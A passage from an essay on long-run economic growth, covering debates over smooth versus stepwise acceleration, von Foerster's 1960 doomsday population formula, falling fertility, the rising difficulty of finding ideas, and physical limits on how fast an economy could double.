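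The causes of growth give better reasons to believe in breaks than the fit itself does. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues that different things drove growth in each era. Foragers who kept moving couldn't accumulate much capital, and biological evolution may have been the main source of growth for most of the foraging era. Farmers could clear land, improve their crops and acquire more draft animals. But they still got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, most were poor and uneducated, and organised research played almost no part in growth. Garfinkel also points to modern countries where growth stayed low under bad political institutions and then surged once that obstacle was gone. Premodern societies may have had many such obstacles at once.

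Christiano accepts the argument for a sudden change with farming. If total food is what people find plus what they grow, and only the amount they grow keeps increasing, then growth changes quickly once farming provides a large share. This is essentially Hanson's plain sum. Christiano is much less convinced about industry. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which farming economies differed from industrial ones, and Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden change less likely, unless there is a reason for all seven to change together.

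Garfinkel thinks these things did change within the same few centuries, partly because some caused others. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which expanding trade raised wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it worth inventing labour-saving machines. Those inventions and a more literate workforce then helped make systematic research worthwhile. But Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain why growth had already sped up between 1500 and 1800. The case for a break therefore seems fairly good for farming and much weaker for industry.

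Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, with no revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites archaeological evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites. This is some evidence against an extra revolution, but a smooth growth curve predicts gradual change at least as well as his model does. Gradual change also conflicts with his preferred fit, in which the farming transition is sharp and barely begins before 6000 BCE.

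In the same discussion, Roodman makes the more theoretical objection that he has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes, whereas a single equation produces smooth acceleration. He also notes that separate jumps don't avoid a singularity. If each mode lasts about the same number of doublings, and its doublings take less than a hundredth as long as those in the previous mode, infinitely many modes fit into a finite time. Hanson considers an infinite series of modes unreasonable and expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

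### How much warning a jump would give

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tests past jumps in growth against a definition Christiano proposed for debates about how suddenly advanced AI could transform the world. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and similarly an eight-year doubling before its first two-year doubling. AI Impacts asked whether output had ever doubled in n years without first doubling in 4n years or less.

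It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BCE, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, and had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years, although records from that time are sparse. The industrial revolution isn't one of the cases, and in De Long's more conservative series, every doubling since 1 CE took at least a third as long as the one before it.

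The first case depends on growth having been very slow before 4000 BCE. In the HYDE database, population doubles about every 2,400 years between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. If that is right, a 1,000-year doubling afterwards doesn't break the rule. But the jump then moves back to the start of farming, because nothing in the earlier record suggests a doubling in under 10,000 years.

So people would have had this kind of warning before the industrial revolution but probably not before farming. A smooth curve always gives this warning unless B is above 2, and the estimates of B for world population and output are well below 2.

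Meeting the definition of a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee much useful notice. In the essay that Finney reproduces, Hanson describes a jump as gradual as the industrial one. World growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, and the rise in 2041 is no larger than a normal fluctuation. Growth is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 150% in 2045. Output grows by about 97% over the four years to the end of 2044, which is very close to a slow takeoff. But about two-thirds of that increase comes in 2044, and at the end of 2043 an observer would have seen only one clearly exceptional year.

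The jump is this fast because Hanson measures how gradual it is in doublings of the new mode. Nearly 70 doublings take more than 400 years if each lasts 6.3 years, but only about three years if each lasts 2.3 weeks. It isn't obvious that transitions scale this way. Finney points out that Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy needs a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies, such as the computer. Hanson's main candidate for the next mode is machines that can do almost all human work. Such machines might remove some of these delays, but we can't infer from past transitions whether they would.

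### What each view makes of the slow period

If growth follows a smooth curve, the past few decades are a serious anomaly. Roodman's curve has predicted too much growth since 1960, and its defenders must attribute the error to bad luck or a change in the feedback loop. AI Impacts finds the long record consistent with accelerating growth, but says growth has fallen far behind the trend and the acceleration has reversed over the last half-century.

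If growth comes in separate modes, a long period without acceleration is much less surprising, because most of history would consist of such periods. It would also be little evidence about when the next jump will come. But a mode with a constant doubling time doesn't predict a fall in the growth rate either, and world growth has dropped from about 5% a year in the 1960s to less than 4%. The fall is a bigger problem for Hanson's preferred version, which predicted that growth would keep rising, a point Christiano makes in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

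The idea of separate jumps fits the slowdown better partly because it predicts less. One reader of Overcoming Bias complained that a new mode "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction. Counting doublings doesn't help much either. According to IEEE Spectrum, the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, compared with nine times for hunting and seven for farming. Hanson took this as a sign that a transition might be overdue, but it could equally mean that modes have no regular length.

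Christiano's own forecast depends less on which view is right because he counts in doublings either way, though he raises the probability of stagnation after decades of slowing growth. The slow period is only about two doublings long. That is evidence against a smooth curve that should have sped up noticeably in that time, but much weaker evidence against a jump that might come only once in eight or ten doublings.

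## Why growth stopped accelerating around 1960

Von Foerster's curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put world population at about 8.3 billion a month earlier. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which draws on UN projections, gives population growth of 0.83% for the year. At that rate, population takes about 83 years to double, the same as for 1900 in Kremer's table.

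### A forecast that worked for thirty years

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and dropped any that they suspected of merely repeating another. Animal populations often grow more slowly as they get more crowded. The paper argues that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. The authors then fitted a superexponential formula to the estimates:

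population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

This corresponds to a scale effect (B) of about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. Each doubling takes about half the time left until the final date. Doubling takes 34 years from 1960, five and a half years from the beginning of 2016, and about five months from the end of 2025.

The stated error on the date is five and a half years either way, so naming an exact day was a joke. The day was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The error range measures how precisely the old data fix the date if the formula is right and growth continues in the same way. It does not account for changes in how people behave.

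The table compares the formula with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and the UN's for 2024.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the final date. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), population began to fall behind the formula at around the same time.

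Population growth rates diverged from the formula much earlier than population totals did. In 1960 the formula implied growth of 1.5% a year, but the actual rate was 2%, because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. By 1980 the formula implied 2.1% and rising, but growth over the following decade was only 1.8%. The extra people from the boom kept the total above the formula's prediction for more than a decade after that, so the formula still seemed accurate in 1990 to anyone who checked only the total.

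Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the formula had been getting steadily more reliable for a thousand years, but growth stopped following it within about twenty years of its publication.

The authors may not have expected anything else. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in 2026, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026) replies in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall treats the model and its record fairly but misses that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and says von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population within bounds and wanted people to act before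 finite resources forced them to.

The 1960 paper is more ambiguous than that. It proposes a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. It also warns that this would be extraordinarily difficult, and never predicts that it will happen. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archive but couldn't fully settle what he had intended.

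The proposal came closer to what happened than the curve did. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the formula, though the paper did consider smaller families. It mentioned taxes and legislation as ways to get them, but apart from China's one-child policy, most of the fall in the birth rate happened without much compulsion.

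### When more output stopped bringing more children

Above some level of income, more output no longer brings more children, so the Malthusian link from output to population no longer holds. Women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55, according to UN figures that Roodman quotes. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives averages of 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself in the long run. Two-thirds of people now live in countries with fewer than two children per two adults, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*.

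Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls, because earlier growth left many young people who have yet to have children. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum. It projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

World output growth fell from 5% a year in the 1960s to 3.5% in 2025. Population growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points over the same period, which directly accounts for most of the 1.5-point slowdown. The share is about 60% if we use the IMF's weaker forecast for 2026. Output per person still grows by more than 2% a year.

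Slower population growth explains why economic growth fell, but not why it failed to rise. Even if population growth had stayed at 2%, output would now be growing by a little under 5% a year, no faster than in the 1960s. On Roodman's curve, though, growth keeps speeding up. So something must also have kept growth in output per person from speeding up.

### Why people have fewer children

The demographic transition is the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that fewer children die, so parents need fewer births to have the family size they want. This can explain a return to about two surviving children per couple, which must have been the average when population hardly grew, but not why so many countries have since fallen well below two.

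The economists Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) offer a more ambitious account, which tries to explain the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and the fall in fertility with a single model. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A larger population produces new technology faster.
2. Fast technological change makes education more valuable, because educated people adapt to new methods more easily.
3. Parents respond by spending more on each child's education, which makes every child more expensive.
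4. At first, rising incomes let parents afford both more children and more schooling, so population growth speeds up.
5. Eventually the higher cost of each child outweighs the effect of rising incomes, and parents have fewer children.

On this account, the feedback loop between people and ideas broke because the faster technological change it produced made education more valuable and lowered fertility, so new ideas no longer led to more people. This effect depends on how fast technology changes rather than how advanced it is. If technological change slowed down a lot, education would become less valuable and fertility might partly recover.

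Roodman's four-input model includes a much weaker version of this. Each doubling of technology makes a given investment about 7% less effective at producing people and about 7% more effective at producing skills. This weakens the link but doesn't eliminate it, which is one reason growth in his simulation can still explode.

Other explanations emphasise the cost of a mother's time, which rises with women's wages, and access to contraception. In a letter MacEachern found, a middle-aged, unwillingly pregnant woman in Nova Scotia told von Foerster in November 1960 that overpopulation would soon solve itself if women could have only the children they wanted. For people in her position, fertility fell because they gained more control over it, and they may not have wanted fewer children than before.

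Recent evidence fits poorly with all of these explanations. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who studied fertility in 236 countries since 1950. They find that country-specific trends now drive the decline in fertility. These trends are negative in 219 countries and haven't levelled off anywhere. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick were surprised that the decline has been concentrated in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. They conclude that none of the usual mechanisms explains this pattern.

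They conjecture that modernity makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. "Modernity" is closer to a label than a mechanism, but they usefully point out that children come in whole numbers, so a small change in difficulty can move many couples from three children to two, or from one to none. Fertility has also been falling in countries that are still fairly poor, which suggests that "above some income" only roughly describes the break.

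They also think world fertility is probably already below replacement, though the UN's figure for 2024 was not. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN does.

### Jones's long-run formula

Fewer people eventually means fewer researchers, and Jones showed in 1995 what this does to technology if ideas get harder to find. He used the same equation for new ideas as the more general version of Kremer's model, but with the number of researchers (R) in place of the whole population:

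yearly increase in technology = g × R × A^φ.

Dividing both sides by the level of technology (A) gives

growth rate of technology = g × R / A^(1 − φ).

If φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction gets larger as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. The growth rate stays constant only if R grows as fast as A^(1 − φ), which grows (1 − φ) times as fast as technology itself. So in the long run,

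growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers / (1 − φ).

The number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, so population growth determines the long-run rate of technological growth. If technology grows faster than population growth can sustain, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows until the two rise at the same rate. Higher research productivity (g) would make the world richer at every date, but would speed up growth only temporarily.

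Growth can accelerate in Kremer's model even with the same equation, because extra output leads to a larger population, which includes more inventors. Once population stops responding to output, the equation gives at best a constant growth rate.

In this example, φ = −1, so each doubling of technology makes the next percentage improvement four times as hard to find. Researchers are a fixed share of the population, which has been growing by 2% a year for a long time, so technology grows by 1% a year. Then population growth suddenly changes to one of the rates in the first column.

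| New population growth | Technology growth after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1% | 0.72% | 0.61% | 0.54% |
| 0% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| −1% | 0.34% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

In this model, technology keeps improving forever if the population stays constant, although ever more slowly. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, technology never gets beyond 1.73 times its starting level, which a constant population would pass after a century.

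Technological growth also adjusts very slowly to a fall in population growth. Even if population growth stops overnight, technological growth takes 50 years to halve. Lower fertility in the 1970s would not have reduced the number of new researchers until the 1990s. Jones's formula therefore can't explain why output per person failed to accelerate in the first decades after 1960, when the number of researchers was still growing quickly.

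Jones's approach is still in use. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) keeps population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, but in its model, capital accumulation and the allocation of resources change how strongly population growth affects productivity. Technological progress can also compensate for a falling population in the model.

### How much harder ideas have become

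Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured φ indirectly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. In the United States, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. They found the same pattern in narrower fields. Doubling the density of computer chips came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, although the doublings kept coming on schedule.

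Their central estimate of φ is −2.1, which means that each doubling of technology makes a given percentage improvement about 8.6 times as hard. The number of researchers would then have to grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

American population growth is far below that. A 23-fold rise over about eighty years is roughly 4% a year, and most of it came from devoting a larger share of people and money to research. Dividing 4% by 3.1 gives technological growth of about 1.3% a year. The United States population grew by 0.7% a year in the 2010s, which would sustain technological growth of only about 0.2%. A rising research share could have made up for falling population growth, which might solve Roodman's puzzle of why American incomes have grown so steadily, but the share can't keep rising forever.

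One reason to be careful with the estimate is that Americans also use ideas from abroad, so the figures compare US research with growth that came partly from research in other countries. Roodman measures research in money and gets a φ of −3, which means that each doubling makes the next improvement 16 times as hard.

Roodman replies that falling returns to research don't rule out accelerating growth, because growth in his model also produces more research. The exponents in his illustrative example show how. Output depends on technology, equipment, people and skills:

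output = technology × equipment^0.3 × people^0.3 × skills^0.3.

Suppose that technology doubles, and that equipment, people and skills all eventually grow in line with output. Output is then proportional to technology × output^0.9, so it is proportional to technology^10. Doubling technology therefore raises output about a thousandfold, and research spending rises by the same factor if it is a fixed share of output. Technological growth needs only a sixteenfold increase in research spending to stay steady, so growth speeds up.

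But a thousandfold rise in output here also requires a thousandfold rise in population. If population stays fixed while equipment and skills grow, output is proportional to technology to the power of 2.5. Doubling technology then raises output and research spending only 5.7-fold, less than the 16-fold rise needed to keep growth from slowing. If skills can't keep growing either, because people have to learn them in a limited lifetime, output and research spending rise only 2.7-fold.

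With these numbers, growth stops accelerating only if population no longer grows with output and ideas also get harder to find. If population still grew with output, growth would accelerate even with a φ of −3. If population were fixed but φ were above −1.5, growth would accelerate as long as skills could keep accumulating. The exponents are only illustrative, and Roodman doesn't run this version. But the calculation suggests that his reply to Bloom and colleagues, although correct, depends heavily on population growing with output, which it no longer does.

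### Three readings of the slowdown

Some economists would conclude that the feedback loop has permanently slowed. People still produce ideas that raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people, so growth depends on how fast the research workforce can expand. If it keeps expanding, because a larger share of people become researchers or because education improves in poorer countries, growth could stay near its present rate for a long time. On this view, growth accelerates in poor societies and normally stops accelerating as they get rich.

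Others think the feedback loop has paused because one link broke. On this view, every other part still works, so acceleration would resume if something else, most obviously machines, could do what extra people used to do. This would explain why population and output stopped accelerating in the same decade. But people could describe almost any permanent change as a pause, so the description is informative only if there is a realistic replacement for people.

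The most pessimistic reading is that growth has already peaked. The 1960s combined falling death rates, high birth rates and the postwar recovery of Europe and Japan, and the world economy may never grow by 5% a year again. If population shrinks and research shares stop rising, growth declines towards zero, as in the last row of the table above. Hanson similarly forecasts centuries with almost no innovation unless cheap human-level AI comes first.

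World growth since 1960 fits all three explanations. The slowdown was so small, and fertility affects ideas so slowly, that another decade of growth at about 3% would hardly help to tell them apart. Some other kinds of evidence would help more.

Fertility mainly affects whether the decline continues. The UN gives only a 0.1% chance that fertility returns to 2.1 within 30 years in the 24 countries where it is below 1.4 and population has already peaked. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* distinguishes yearly birth rates, which can fall temporarily when women are only having children later, from the number of children each generation of women ends up having. If that number recovered to two or more per woman, the most pessimistic reading would become much less likely. But a recovery to just over two wouldn't bring back acceleration, because the Malthusian link requires population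 to respond to output.

A better test would come from rich countries where the share of people in research stops rising. If the estimate of Bloom and colleagues is about right, growth in output per person should then gradually fall well below 1% a year. If it stayed near 1.7% for several decades, either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than they think, or something other than researchers is producing them. Growth in poorer countries is much weaker evidence, because they can grow for a long time by adopting existing technology.

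Whether the slowdown is permanent or temporary depends on whether research can expand without more people. One test would be to measure how much faster a laboratory produces new ideas when it gets ten times the equipment but no extra staff. If it hardly speeds up, the number of researchers remains the limit and the feedback loop stays slow. If ideas increase nearly in proportion to equipment, the loop could close again through output and equipment alone. This evidence could come much sooner than evidence from fertility or national growth rates, because it doesn't require waiting for a generation to grow up.

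## Whether the doubling time has a lower bound

If the feedback loop closed again through output and equipment, growth could speed up, but not forever. The speedup could stop at a ceiling on the size of the economy, which limits how many doublings are left, or at a floor on the doubling time. Arguments about growth often confuse these two limits.

Bacteria in a flask have both a maximum population and a minimum doubling time. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can double every 20 minutes in rich broth. A single cell has a dry mass of about 0.3 picograms, so at that pace its descendants would outweigh the Earth in about 45 hours if they didn't run out of broth first. Bacteria in a smaller flask stop growing sooner, but the flask's size has almost no effect on how fast they double until then. Similarly, a good argument that economic growth has to end doesn't show that it must be slow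 in the meantime.

### How many doublings are left

Energy gives a rough idea of how far away the limits on growth are. According to Do the Math, a blog by the physicist Tom Murphy, as much solar energy reaches Earth in an hour as people use in a year. A year has about 8,770 hours, so energy use could double about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight reaching Earth. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so matching the Sun's whole output would take another 31 doublings.

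| Ceiling on energy use | Doublings left | At 20 years each | At 1 year each | At 1 month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 260 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 880 years | 44 years | 3 years 8 months |

If the estimate of present energy use is wrong by a factor of two, the number of doublings left before the ceiling changes by only one. The time left depends far more on the doubling time, which we can't work out from the ceiling.

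Waste heat also limits how much energy can be used on Earth itself. *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, also by Murphy and published in Scientific American, calculates that if energy use keeps growing at about its present rate, water will boil at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years. This would happen whatever the energy source, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At the 2.3% a year that Murphy's blog assumes, 400 years is 13 or 14 doublings. An economy could get around this limit by moving its heaviest energy use off the planet, or by producing more with each unit of energy.

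The best-known argument of this kind is about output instead of energy. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky builds on an analysis from Overcoming Bias. He supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2% a year, his guess at the rate for countries that can't grow by catching up with richer ones. In 8,200 years the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. At the IMF's 3.5% growth rate for 2025, the economy would reach that size in about 4,700 years.

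Karnofsky thinks science and resources will run out long before then, so growth at today's rate must be a temporary phase. This would make the present century one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. He expects the phase to end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion of even faster growth. By his figures, an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20 years.

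Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* responds to readers who objected that people could keep improving the quality of life without using more materials. The objection has some force, because value depends on how people arrange atoms, and there are vastly more possible arrangements than atoms. Nobody could cross the galaxy in 250 years, but this changes the answer very little, since the Sun alone has about 10^57 atoms, enough for 190 doublings compared with 232 for the whole galaxy.

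His conclusion that growth of a few percent a year can't last for tens of thousands of years therefore seems right, give or take a few thousand years. But the argument limits only the economy's eventual size, so it doesn't rule out an economy that doubles every month for up to about twenty years.

### What a floor does to an accelerating curve

A growth curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if its doubling time can shrink toward zero. Any lower bound above zero prevents this. If every doubling takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year, so output stays finite.

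Even if the doubling time has a lower bound, an economy could still grow enormously before reaching it. If the latest doubling took 19 years and the scale effect (B) is 0.55, the doubling time falls to a lower bound of f years after log₂(19/f) / 0.55 doublings.

| Floor | Doublings before the curve reaches it | Growth in output | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7 | 3-fold | 19 years |
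| 5 years | 3.5 | 11-fold | 30 years |
| 1 year | 7.7 | 210-fold | 39 years |
| 1 month | 14.2 | 19,000-fold | 41 years |
| 20 minutes | 34.4 | 20-billion-fold | 41 years |

World growth fell behind this curve decades ago, so these dates aren't forecasts. But the table shows how much the size of the explosion depends on the floor. With a floor of ten years, output triples and then grows steadily at about 7% a year. With a floor of one month, output grows more than it has since the Stone Age, and most of that growth happens within a few years.

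A limit on the economy's size can also stop growth from accelerating before the doubling time reaches its lower bound. If energy use rose in step with output, then after 13 doublings the economy would be using all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the latest doubling would have taken about seven weeks. A lower bound shorter than that would make no difference to an economy confined to Earth unless the economy learned to produce much more with each unit of energy.

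Roodman accepts that the infinity in his curve can't be real. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity as a sign that someone has applied a model outside the conditions it fits. He then lists three things his model leaves out.

One of these is time, because the equations treat investment and invention as a continuous stream that affects the whole economy instantly. Roodman thinks this may be close enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. If he moves a simulation forward in small steps instead, output never becomes infinite, although it does become too large for the computer to store. He concedes that output would still get "stupendously big". The steps don't set a lower bound on the doubling time, because a growth rate that depends on the size of the economy a week ago is always finite but can still rise without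 limit.

The model also fixes how people divide output between consumption and the various kinds of investment. This assumption does little harm when growth settles to a steady rate, but if growth explodes, people would see their circumstances changing radically and presumably save more or less than before, which could speed up or slow the explosion.

The last omission is the physical limit that sunlight and the heat of the Earth's interior place on the flow of useful energy, and therefore on output. Roodman's main simulation holds natural resources constant, which slows growth but doesn't prevent the explosion. He also simulates a resource that runs out, though it would grow by 0.1% a year if left alone. In that simulation, the takeoff comes about 1,000 years earlier, but the boom ends in collapse.

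Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, mainly because people would react as resources ran down. But they would have less time to react if the economy grew faster. An economy that uses an eighth of a resource's yearly supply will need all of it after three doublings, which take 60 years if the economy doubles every 20 years and three years if it doubles every year.

### People and equipment

A lower bound on the doubling time of the whole economy has to apply to every feedback loop that could drive growth. If it applies to only one loop, another loop can still make the economy double faster.

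Human reproduction is the clearest case of a lower bound on the doubling time of one particular feedback loop. Suppose every woman gives birth, at an average age of 25, to eight children who survive to adulthood. Each generation is then four times as large as the last, and the population doubles every 12.5 years. With four surviving children, it doubles every 25 years, which is the pace Malthus reported for the United States.

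A feedback loop that runs only through population growth can't have a doubling time much shorter than about a decade. Better technology would hardly change this, because children take so long to grow up. This limit is close to the world economy's present doubling time, and it may be one reason a doubling time of a year seems absurd. But it has never applied to output, because output per person can rise too.

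For equipment, the doubling time depends on how long the existing stock takes to produce its own replacement and on how much of its output people save. Suppose the world's buildings and machines are worth three years of output, and that output rises in proportion to them. Roodman puts investment in them at about a quarter of output and assumes that they lose 3% of their value each year. Then

growth rate = 0.25/3 − 0.03,

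which is about 5.3% a year, a doubling time of 13 years. If people saved half of all output, the doubling time would fall to about five years. If they saved everything and consumed nothing, it would be 2.3 years.

An economy can't save more than its entire output, so this one can't double in less than 2.3 years. In practice it would take longer, because people have to eat and because extra machines add less and less to output without extra workers to run them. But this limit assumes that equipment takes three years to produce its own value, as today's does. If machines could do so in a month, the limit would be 36 times lower, before wear and tear.

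A fast-growing economy would also have less reason to build things to last. In an economy that doubles every year, everything built more than five years ago makes up only about 3% of the stock, so a factory that lasts 50 years is hardly more useful than one that lasts ten. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast interview about industrial growth driven by AI, makes the related point that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits such an economy. It also gives a rough doubling time of one year for an economy that reproduces itself with free labour.

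Construction delays set a softer kind of limit. Suppose that a machine takes a year to build and install, and that it then makes copies of itself at a steady rate and never wears out. The machines that start work today are the ones that other machines began a year ago, when there were fewer of them. If each machine begins r copies a year, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−g).

| Doubling time | Copies each machine must begin per year |
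|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 5.5 |
| 3 months | 44 |
| 1 month | 34,000 |

No doubling time is strictly impossible, but the machines would have to be implausibly productive to double in much less than a quarter of the delay. The same arithmetic applies to raising and training workers. If people take 20 years to grow up, a population would need more than two births per adult every year to double every five years.

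Delays slow a loop only when they affect something it can't do without. If large power stations take five years to build and solar panels take a few months, the power stations hold back growth only while panels can't supply enough power instead. Once they can, a small fast sector can take over the economy even if the slow parts don't speed up, as in Hanson's model. This works only if the fast sector can supply its own needs, and a modern factory depends on an enormous number of suppliers.

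Countries that grew quickly while catching up with richer ones provide some evidence on how these limits combine in practice. Japan's output doubled in about seven years in the 1960s, and China kept up that pace for roughly three decades after 1980. Both were building cities, power stations and factories at the same time, and training people to run them. So saving, construction and learning don't force a large society to take twenty years over each doubling.

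These countries could copy existing methods, buy machinery from abroad and move farm workers into factories, which a country can do only once. Catch-up growth is therefore good evidence about how quickly people can build and learn, but hardly any evidence about how quickly they can invent. It's also some evidence that a society of human workers can't easily grow much faster, since no large country has sustained a doubling time well below seven years. I don't put much weight on that, because catching up gets harder for other reasons as a country approaches the leaders.

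### Experiments and distance

Inventing has its own delays, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. Suppose technology takes 20 years to double, and two of those years go to experiments that each depend on the previous one's result. Unlimited researchers and equipment might shrink the other 18 years to almost nothing, but the sequential experiments would still take two years.

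If a new wheat variety, for example, needs ten generations of selection and the breeder gets one harvest a year, it takes ten years no matter how many fields the breeder plants. But breeders can grow several generations a year indoors under artificial light. Many sequential delays probably also depend on a particular method and persist because a faster one hasn't been worth paying for. Others are harder to avoid, such as the wait to find out whether a material lasts for thirty years or whether a drug is safe over a lifetime. Estimates of how much research has to happen in sequence are mostly guesswork.

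This limit applies more to acceleration than to growth itself. An economy that already has fast-copying equipment can keep doubling without new experiments. But copying alone never shortens the doubling time, so an economy must first make the discoveries that allow a very short one.

Distance sets a more fundamental limit, because nothing travels faster than light. This limit hardly matters on Earth, where light would take about 0.07 seconds to travel along the surface to the far side of the planet. Goods move much more slowly, and a container ship takes about a month to get from East Asia to northern Europe. An economy that doubled every month would have to fly its parts or make them close to where it used them, which would be expensive but physically possible.

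The speed of light limits growth far more once an economy has outgrown the Sun and needs matter and energy from other stars. At best, the economy can then expand as a sphere at close to light speed. A sphere's volume doubles when its radius grows by 26%, which takes 20 years at a radius of 77 light-years and 260 years at 1,000 light-years. The minimum doubling time for this kind of growth therefore gets longer as the economy gets larger, whereas on an accelerating curve doubling times get shorter. An economy can grow faster than this only by getting more out of the matter it already has. This limit applies only after the 44 doublings of energy use that the Sun allows.

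### What it costs to make a copy

The most general candidate for a lower bound comes from thermodynamics, since every feedback loop has to make more of something. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the entropy that copying produces. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and by the second law the total can't be expected to fall. England showed that the harder a process is to reverse, the more entropy it has to produce. Copying is almost impossible to reverse. For example, nobody has seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and some food.

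The argument begins with single atoms. At that scale the laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards, and the odds of a change compared with its exact reverse depend only on how much heat it releases. England averaged this over all the atomic arrangements that a microbiologist would count as "one bacterium" or "two bacteria". For anything that copies itself at a rate g and falls back into its ingredients at a rate δ, the result is

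entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ).

Entropy here is measured in multiples of Boltzmann's constant. The left side includes both the heat released, divided by temperature, and the change in disorder inside the system.

England first applied this to an RNA molecule that copies itself by forming a single chemical bond. The RNA doubles in an hour, and the bond has a half-life of about four years. The minimum heat is 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. In DNA, the same bond has a half-life of about 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16. The reaction can't supply that much heat, so DNA couldn't copy itself this way at the same speed.

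For *E. coli*, England had to estimate the chance that a cell would spontaneously fall apart into food. He used the chance that all 1.6 billion of its peptide bonds, which hold its proteins together, would break in the time the cell takes to divide. A single bond lasts about 600 years on average. This gives a minimum of about 42 units of entropy per bond. The cell releases about 220 units of heat per bond, less than six times the minimum. An earlier draft, England (2012), put the ratio at less than three because it estimated the same chance differently, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

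This isn't a lower bound on the doubling time, though it can look like one that bacteria have nearly reached. The formula limits only the ratio of g to δ, and the doubling time depends on their difference. England points out that a molecule could therefore copy itself arbitrarily fast without releasing more heat per copy, as long as it also fell apart proportionally faster.

In this formula, faster copying raises the minimum entropy per copy only slightly, even if durability stays the same. Doubling the speed adds 0.69 units. Going from one copy every 20 years to one every 20 minutes, a speedup of about 500,000 times, adds 13 units. A cell gets about 20 units from a single molecule of ATP, its standard fuel.

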